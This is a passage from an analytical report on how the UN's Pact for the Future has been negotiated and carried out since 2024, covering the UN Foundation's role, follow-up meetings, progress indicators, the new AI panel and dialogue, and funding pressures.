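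Guterres had also wanted to repurpose the Trusteeship Council, a UN body that once supervised territories on their way to independence, to act for future generations, but the Pact does not give it that role. He could, however, set up a Futures Lab without a new treaty or a Charter amendment, and by September 2024 the Lab was organising side events at the Action Days.

The Emergency Platform is harder to trace to the Foundation. The main evidence from 2021 is Cousens's statement that the Foundation had long supported the idea. Steven and Francuz recommended more investment in preventing shocks but did not recommend a platform.

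Guterres originally proposed that a sufficiently large crisis of any kind would automatically trigger the platform, which would bring together governments, UN bodies, international banks, companies and experts. He stressed in 2021 that it would not be a permanent institution. In March 2023, after hearing from Member States, the United Nations issued a policy brief describing it as "a set of protocols that could be activated when needed".

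These reassurances were probably meant to address worries that the Secretary-General would take power from governments and that the platform would duplicate existing UN bodies. The Foundation's brief said the platform would be temporary and would not duplicate other bodies' work, and its explainer for young people, from Our Future Agenda, said the platform "respects each country's unique development journey and political independence". The Stimson Center, an American think tank, also supported the idea, calling it "both timely and necessary" while acknowledging that it had critics.

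In the Pact, governments promised to strengthen the response to complex global shocks, and asked the Secretary-General to consider how the UN could do so within existing authorities and in consultation with them. The Pact contains no Emergency Platform and no automatic trigger. On the day it passed, Cousens (2024) wrote in *The Summit of the Future* that the Secretary-General had "renewed authority to convene a global response" to such a shock. That reading is generous, because the Pact supports a role he already had in bringing governments together during a crisis.

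### Too much access or too little

The late amendment that nearly upset the Summit was partly about who should direct the UN. Russia and a few allies, including Belarus, Iran and North Korea, wanted the Pact to state that intergovernmental decisions must drive the UN's work. They also wanted it to repeat the Charter's rule against UN intervention in matters that are essentially domestic.

There is a reasonable case for the first part of the objection. Governments must carry out and pay for what the UN agrees, and nobody elects charities or youth coalitions. Groups with rich donors and staff in New York can attend more meetings than a small organisation in a poor country, so a larger role for outside groups may give more influence to those that already have the most. The objection also has some force against private help for negotiators, because other governments and the public cannot see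 what advice a charity gave.

But the need for the amendment is less clear. Only governments could propose wording and block agreement, and they had weakened or left out several ideas that outside groups favoured. Some of the amendment's sponsors severely restrict independent organisations at home, so fair procedure was probably not their only concern.

The Assembly never voted on these arguments. A government could have supported the motion to set the amendment aside just because reopening one paragraph might have led others to reopen more, so the vote does not show how many governments wanted a larger role for civil society.

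Governments negotiated the Pact in closed meetings, and many civil society groups complained that they had to rely on written submissions, separate consultations and whatever sympathetic diplomats told them. Some groups had campaigned for a senior UN envoy for civil society, which the Pact did not create. Denmark's mission and others had already published recommendations in 2021 on giving civil society a meaningful part in the UN's work, and Guterres's office listed those recommendations among the sources for *Our Common Agenda*.

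The Action Days did not resolve this complaint. The UN's draft programme said that civil society, young people and others had "all played a key role in shaping the Pact for the Future". But by the time of the Action Days, governments were settling the last disputes over the text, and many of the side events were about how to carry out the Pact. People who could afford to come to New York could meet officials and each other, but it was too late for most of them to change the wording.

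The Foundation helped to organise the UNMute event, which was about giving more groups a hearing. But it could also invite ambassadors to private conversations during the negotiations, and most of the groups asking for better access had no comparable way to reach them.

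## Carrying out the Pact since September 2024

On the day governments adopted the Pact, Cousens called it and its two annexes "a floor, not a ceiling" for international cooperation. She wrote that a summit changes nothing by itself, so a lasting coalition of countries from the global South and North would have to take the main proposals forward, with help from universities, businesses, campaign groups and citizens. She wanted progress at every large meeting before the 2028 review, including the COP30 climate talks in Brazil, the first G20 summit in Africa and a new UN summit on the world economy.

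Cousens also expected the Pact's legacy on peace and security to come from changes less visible than Security Council reform. Her examples included a larger role for the Peacebuilding Commission, which helps countries avoid returning to war, and a proposed agreement on autonomous weapons.

### The official follow-up

No court can enforce the Pact, so the official follow-up consists mainly of meetings where governments and UN officials report what they have done. The SDG Knowledge Hub, a news service run by IISD, has covered six of these meetings.

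| Date | Meeting | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | First General Assembly dialogue | Means of carrying out the Pact |
| 19 May 2025 | Second General Assembly dialogue | Monitoring and evaluation |
| 17 July 2025 | Third General Assembly dialogue | Preparing the 2028 review |
| 27 February 2026 | Briefing by Germany, Namibia and the Secretary-General's office | Progress since the Summit |
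| 24 April 2026 | General Assembly dialogue on UN80 | Connecting the Pact with UN reform |
| 14 July 2026 | Informal General Assembly meeting | Taking stock before 2028 |

At the third dialogue, governments said the 2028 review should go beyond taking stock to give political direction and produce measurable outcomes. Some proposed splitting it into technical and political tracks. Philemon Yang, then president of the General Assembly, wanted the 2028 review to draw on other reviews, including those of the Pact's two annexes.

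Yang's successor, Annalena Baerbock, told the February 2026 briefing that carrying out the Pact was a "test of credibility" for international cooperation, and pointed out that most of the commitments belong to Member States. Guy Ryder, the UN's head of policy, could report only on the work assigned to the UN. According to the SDG Knowledge Hub, he announced a system for tracking that work, with a public dashboard. Several governments asked for better indicators and more transparent reporting.

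The April meeting dealt with UN80, the cost-cutting and reform programme that Guterres began in 2025. UN80 covers the UN's budgets, its structure and the thousands of tasks governments have given it. Baerbock called UN80 the "delivery mechanism" for the Pact, and Guterres described the two as parts of a single strategy.

The one-day stocktaking that Baerbock had promised in February took place in July. Participants agreed that the 2028 review and the talks on what should follow the Sustainable Development Goals were the time to turn the 56 actions into measurable outcomes. Baerbock wanted heads of state and government to attend the review.

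### Progress and setbacks

Amina Mohammed, the Deputy Secretary-General, listed achievements at the July meeting, most of them financial. She said that multilateral development banks could now lend at least $700 billion more, the SDG Knowledge Hub reported. She also mentioned a new UN dialogue on credit ratings, continuing reform of the extra charges the International Monetary Fund adds to some loans, and a working Borrowers' Platform, where countries in debt can share advice.

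The $700 billion, the largest figure anyone has connected with the Pact, is a weak measure of the Pact's effect. It is the amount the banks could lend, and governments still have to borrow the money and spend it well. The World Bank had also started lending more from the same capital in 2023, a year before the Summit.

The work on alternatives to GDP is a smaller achievement, but its connection to the Pact is much clearer. In the Pact, governments asked Guterres to appoint an expert group on the subject. The group delivered its proposal within a year. Governments have begun negotiating over what to do with it but have not yet agreed to measure progress differently.

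Guterres also told the April meeting that the first Biennial Summit on the global economy had taken place. Cousens had hoped this summit would "seal the deal to finance sustainable development". Guterres said, more modestly, that it had helped align global finance with the Sustainable Development Goals.

The Stimson Center's *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* (2026) contains a much more systematic review. Its researchers divided 40 of the Pact's 56 actions into 452 indicators, compared the latest figures for each with an earlier baseline, and plan to cover the other 16 actions in 2027. Snyder and Yusuf, in *Turning the Pact for the Future into SDG Action*, give the results:

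| Change since the baseline | Share of indicators |
|---|---|
| Substantive progress | 29% |
| Minimal progress | 27% |
| No progress | 30% |
| Regression | 14% |

More than half of the indicators therefore improved, but fewer than a third improved by much. Indicators regressed more often in the chapters on peace and security (20%) and global governance (17%). The peace and security figure is discouraging, given Cousens's hope of quieter progress on peace, but it covers the whole chapter and does not show what happened to the particular measures she had in mind.

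Many of the indicators come from the Sustainable Development Goals, so governments don't have to report the same thing twice. The indicator for the promise to reduce violence, for instance, is the number of conflict deaths per 100,000 people. Deaths could fall because of a ceasefire unrelated to the Pact. The scores are therefore better evidence of progress toward what governments promised than of the Pact's effect on that progress.

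Civil society groups published two reports on the Pact's first year in September 2025, through a partnership called the Summit of the Future Information Clearinghouse. One reviewed progress on all five chapters and both annexes. The other drew on a survey of more than 100 organisations and, according to the SDG Knowledge Hub, found a "cautious but hopeful" mood. The survey was also meant to promote groups already working on the Pact, so it probably missed many that had lost interest. The Clearinghouse is not fully separate from the Stimson Center, since one of its five partners, the Global Governance Innovation Network, works with the Center on its reviews.

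African leaders were more impatient. In September 2026 the presidents of Namibia, Senegal and Kenya joined other officials in New York to assess the Pact's first two years. Namibia had helped lead the negotiations on it. allAfrica's *Africa Demands Action* (2026) reports that the group and its development partners called for urgent action to turn the Pact's promises into measurable results for ordinary Africans. Claver Gatete, who heads the UN Economic Commission for Africa, asked for adequately financed programmes, according to the commission's *Pact for the Future must produce measurable results for Africans* (2026).

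### The two AI bodies

In the Global Digital Compact, governments agreed to create a scientific panel on artificial intelligence (AI) and a regular international discussion about how to govern it. Costa Rica and Spain led later negotiations on the details, which the General Assembly settled in resolution 79/325 in August 2025.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. Its main job is to write a yearly summary of research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The summary is meant to help policymakers without recommending specific policies. The Panel's remit excludes military uses of AI.

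The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners, where the Panel presents its findings. The resolution scheduled the Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, alongside other UN events.

The SDG Knowledge Hub reported that by April 2026 Guterres was citing the launch of both bodies as progress under the Pact. This is one of the easier results to trace, because the Compact called for them and the Assembly then created them. It is much less clear whether either has changed how any government regulates AI. At the July stocktaking, some speakers wanted binding safeguards, which neither body has the power to impose.

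The Foundation's documented role is indirect. It reports helping Sweden and Zambia while they led the negotiations on the Compact, but the plans it published after the Summit include nothing about the Panel or the Dialogue. One group in its youth programme has since started a digital skills project in which young people will also write policy proposals, but this is separate from the Panel and the Dialogue.

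### The Foundation's promises of October 2024

A month after the Summit, the Foundation's youth programme, Our Future Agenda, set out the next steps, several of which are specific enough to check.

| Plan in October 2024 | Position by late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the Group of Friends for Future Generations | The group is active | Done, though the Foundation's share is unclear |
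| Invest in young people's projects through the Funders Collective | A pilot that coordinates existing funders | Changed |
| Use the African youth Panel of the Future to help design a 2100 Roadmap | Events and a podcast, with a white paper promised | Partly done |
| Have a 2100 taskforce guide work towards 2027 | Youth groups are preparing the Roadmap | Changed; no public record of the taskforce's work |
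| Hold town halls in Spain, Brazil and South Africa | Held in Brazil | Partly done; the other two are unclear |
| Support the co-facilitators of the 2025 Financing for Development conference | The conference took place | Unclear |
| Support the Zambia forum of April 2025 | The forum took place | No public record of the support |

The Group of Friends is the most successful item on the list. Such groups are informal alliances of countries that promote a subject at the UN. This one formed at the Summit with at least 13 members, including Jamaica, Kenya, Indonesia and the Netherlands, which makes it the kind of North-South coalition Cousens had asked for. The Foundation said its own work had given the group "critical support".

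Others have been more visible than the Foundation since then. According to the School of International Futures' *The DFG and the UN80 Initiative* (2025), the school led a series of meetings on the Declaration in 2025 with Kenya, Jamaica and the Netherlands. It hosted another in July 2026, where Jamaica's ambassador described the group's work. The school's *From Declaration to Delivery* (2026) lists the Foundation among more than 30 organisations and diplomatic missions that attended. The Foundation may also be helping the group in private, as it helped negotiators before the Summit.

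Speakers at the July meeting gave examples of governments and citizens planning further ahead. Argentina's parliament has a Committee for the Future, and the Netherlands has a Generation Test for assessing how a policy would affect different age groups. In Rivers State in Nigeria, thousands of people helped write a plan for 2050. The School of International Futures presents these as signs that the Declaration is working, but the Dutch had been discussing their test for years before governments adopted the Declaration. Kenya's diplomats were still asking for a UN special envoy for future generations, almost two years after governments had only taken note of the idea.

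The Funders Collective has changed since it was announced. Plan International's *A new era for youth funding* (2024) announced it four days after the Pact was adopted and emphasized flexible, multi-year funding. In October the Foundation promised to "intensify investments in youth-led innovation". Our Future Agenda's *Funders Collective* now describes a pilot that connects existing funders and is "not another traditional fund", and the Foundation is its interim secretariat.

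Nearly half of youth-led organisations have yearly budgets below $5,000, according to the Collective, and many cannot cope with complicated applications. Persuading large donors to simplify their rules might therefore help more of them than one small new fund would. But the Collective also aims to increase pooled money for youth groups, and it does not state on its website how much it has raised or paid out. It features projects such as Girl Up's small grants and an emergency fund run by CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society groups, but these belong to its member organisations and are not new money from the Collective.

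The Panel of the Future brings together 11 young Africans who work in fields such as health, education and technology. Chido Mpemba, then the African Union's youth envoy, convened it with the Foundation. In November 2024 its members took part in a town hall at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, and *Africa's Panel of the Future amplified youth priorities* (The Observer Zimbabwe, 2024) names the Foundation as a supporter. A podcast followed in 2025, pairing young Africans with political leaders and policy experts.

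Mpemba's term as envoy ended in March 2025. By August she was advising the head of the African Union's executive on women, gender and youth, according to the podcast Future of Africa (2025). Her new job may help the panel because it keeps her close to the African Union's leadership, but the panel has lost the link it had through her old office. Our Future Agenda's *Panel of the Future* promises a white paper based on a year of discussions.

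The panel was supposed to be part of a larger taskforce of older and younger leaders, which would plan as far ahead as 2100. Our Future Agenda's *The Future is Now*, an account of the work in December 2025, doesn't mention the taskforce. It instead describes five groups of young people, organised through the chat service Discord, who were collecting evidence and ideas for the Roadmap on subjects from climate adaptation to international finance. The Foundation plans to publish the Roadmap in 2027, at the last summit on the Sustainable Development Goals.

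The Brazilian town hall took place in November 2025, during COP30 in Belém. Our Future Agenda (2025) reports that Next Generation Fellows led it and that it prepared the ground for a Belém Declaration on Future Generations. Our Future Agenda's *Unlock the Future* counts town halls in 18 countries so far and says their ideas are "already informing national policies", but names none of these policies.

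The Foundation had also promised to help Mexico, Nepal, Norway and Zambia throughout the negotiations for the Financing for Development conference, which met in Seville in mid-2025. Governments adopted the Compromiso de Sevilla there, and delegates at the 2026 stocktaking praised the agreement as a practical framework for reforming international finance. It is unclear how much help the Foundation gave the four countries, so the Foundation cannot be credited with the agreement.

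More than 250 people from over 50 countries attended the forum on the world's least developed countries in Lusaka, Zambia, from 1 to 3 April 2025, according to *Empowering the Most Vulnerable Nations*, a newsletter from UN-OHRLLS, the UN office that works with those countries. The office organised the forum with Finland and Zambia. Global Issues' *UN-backed forum seeks to boost resilience of world's Least Developed Countries* (2025) names three research and policy organisations as partners, but not the Foundation.

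The Foundation had wanted to bring long-term planning and the Declaration on Future Generations into the forum. The newsletter describes sessions on farming, water, energy and social protection, and one where young people and researchers presented ideas, but it doesn't mention the Declaration. Any help the Foundation gave Zambia must have been private.

### Other funders and monitors

The Secretary-General's office coordinates the UN's work on the Pact, and two grants have paid for part of this. Both come from the UN Peace and Development Trust Fund, which the UN set up in 2016 after China pledged $200 million over ten years. China has since agreed to keep paying $20 million a year through 2030.

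| Project | Budget | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing Our Common Agenda and following up on the Summit of the Future | $940,227 | February 2025 to July 2026 |
| Spearheading the Pact Implementation | $525,252 | July to December 2026 |

The budgets total almost $1.5 million, more than the Ford and Hilton foundations are known to have given the UN Foundation for *Our Common Agenda*. The United Nations' *Advancing Our Common Agenda* reports that the larger grant supported more than 40 meetings of a UN task force, over 20 briefings by Guterres for Member States, and a tool for tracking the Pact. Most of these activities would be difficult to connect to a change in any country.

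The original version of the tool was probably less complete than the UN's description of the first grant suggests. According to that description, the tool tracks all the Pact's commitments in real time, but Ryder described a system for actions led by the UN. The United Nations' *Spearheading the Pact Implementation* says that the office would use the second grant to upgrade the system "to enable real-time tracking".

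Taking money from a government raises some of the same questions as taking it from a charity. The first grant also supported Ryder's visit to China in March 2025, which included interviews with Chinese state media and a conference in Boao. China was paying for part of the UN's work on an agreement that China itself had negotiated, although the UN has good reasons to discuss the Pact with a permanent member of the Security Council. The trust fund does publish each project's budget and dates, so outsiders can at least see the arrangement.

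The Stimson Center has become the best-documented outside monitor. Besides its yearly reviews, it works with the Global Governance Innovation Network on the Pact Innovation Forum, an informal series of meetings where diplomats, UN officials and researchers discuss how to carry out the Pact. The network's *Pact Innovation Forum* lists sixteen countries' missions as co-sponsors of a February 2025 discussion, including those of five of the six countries that had led the Summit negotiations. The Global Challenges Foundation and one of the Rockefeller family's charities helped host retreats near New York.

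The UN Foundation does not appear among the hosts. Its own follow-up has focused on young people and future generations, while the Stimson Center covers the whole Pact. The Center has also proposed ten priorities for visible results by 2028, including ending hunger, reforming the Security Council and governing AI. Choosing a few priorities makes political sense because few ministers can keep track of 56 actions, but less popular promises could then get even less attention.

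### Less money for the work

The Stimson Center says cuts in foreign aid and in funding for international organisations have held back the Pact. Official aid fell by 23.1% between 2024 and 2025. The UN is also short of cash, which the Center calls an "extreme liquidity crisis".

Falling aid most directly damages the promises on hunger, health and development, because poor countries need money to carry them out. The UN's cash shortage is shrinking the departments whose staff write the reports, advise governments and organise the reviews that the Pact requires. Lack of money does not explain every failure. Governments could agree on a larger Security Council without spending much, and they have not done so.

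Supporters of UN80 argue that reform can make up for some of the losses, because governments have given the UN many overlapping tasks and dropping the least useful ones would free staff for the Pact. This is plausible, but governments would have to agree on which tasks to drop, and each task had supporters when the UN took it on. Cutting posts is quicker than reaching that agreement, so the UN may lose staff before its workload shrinks.

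The Secretary-General's office could face the same problem. Its second grant from the trust fund ends on 31 December 2026, the last day of Guterres's term. The 2028 review will then be more than 20 months away, and the next Secretary-General will have to decide how much of the office's work on the Pact to continue and who should pay for it.
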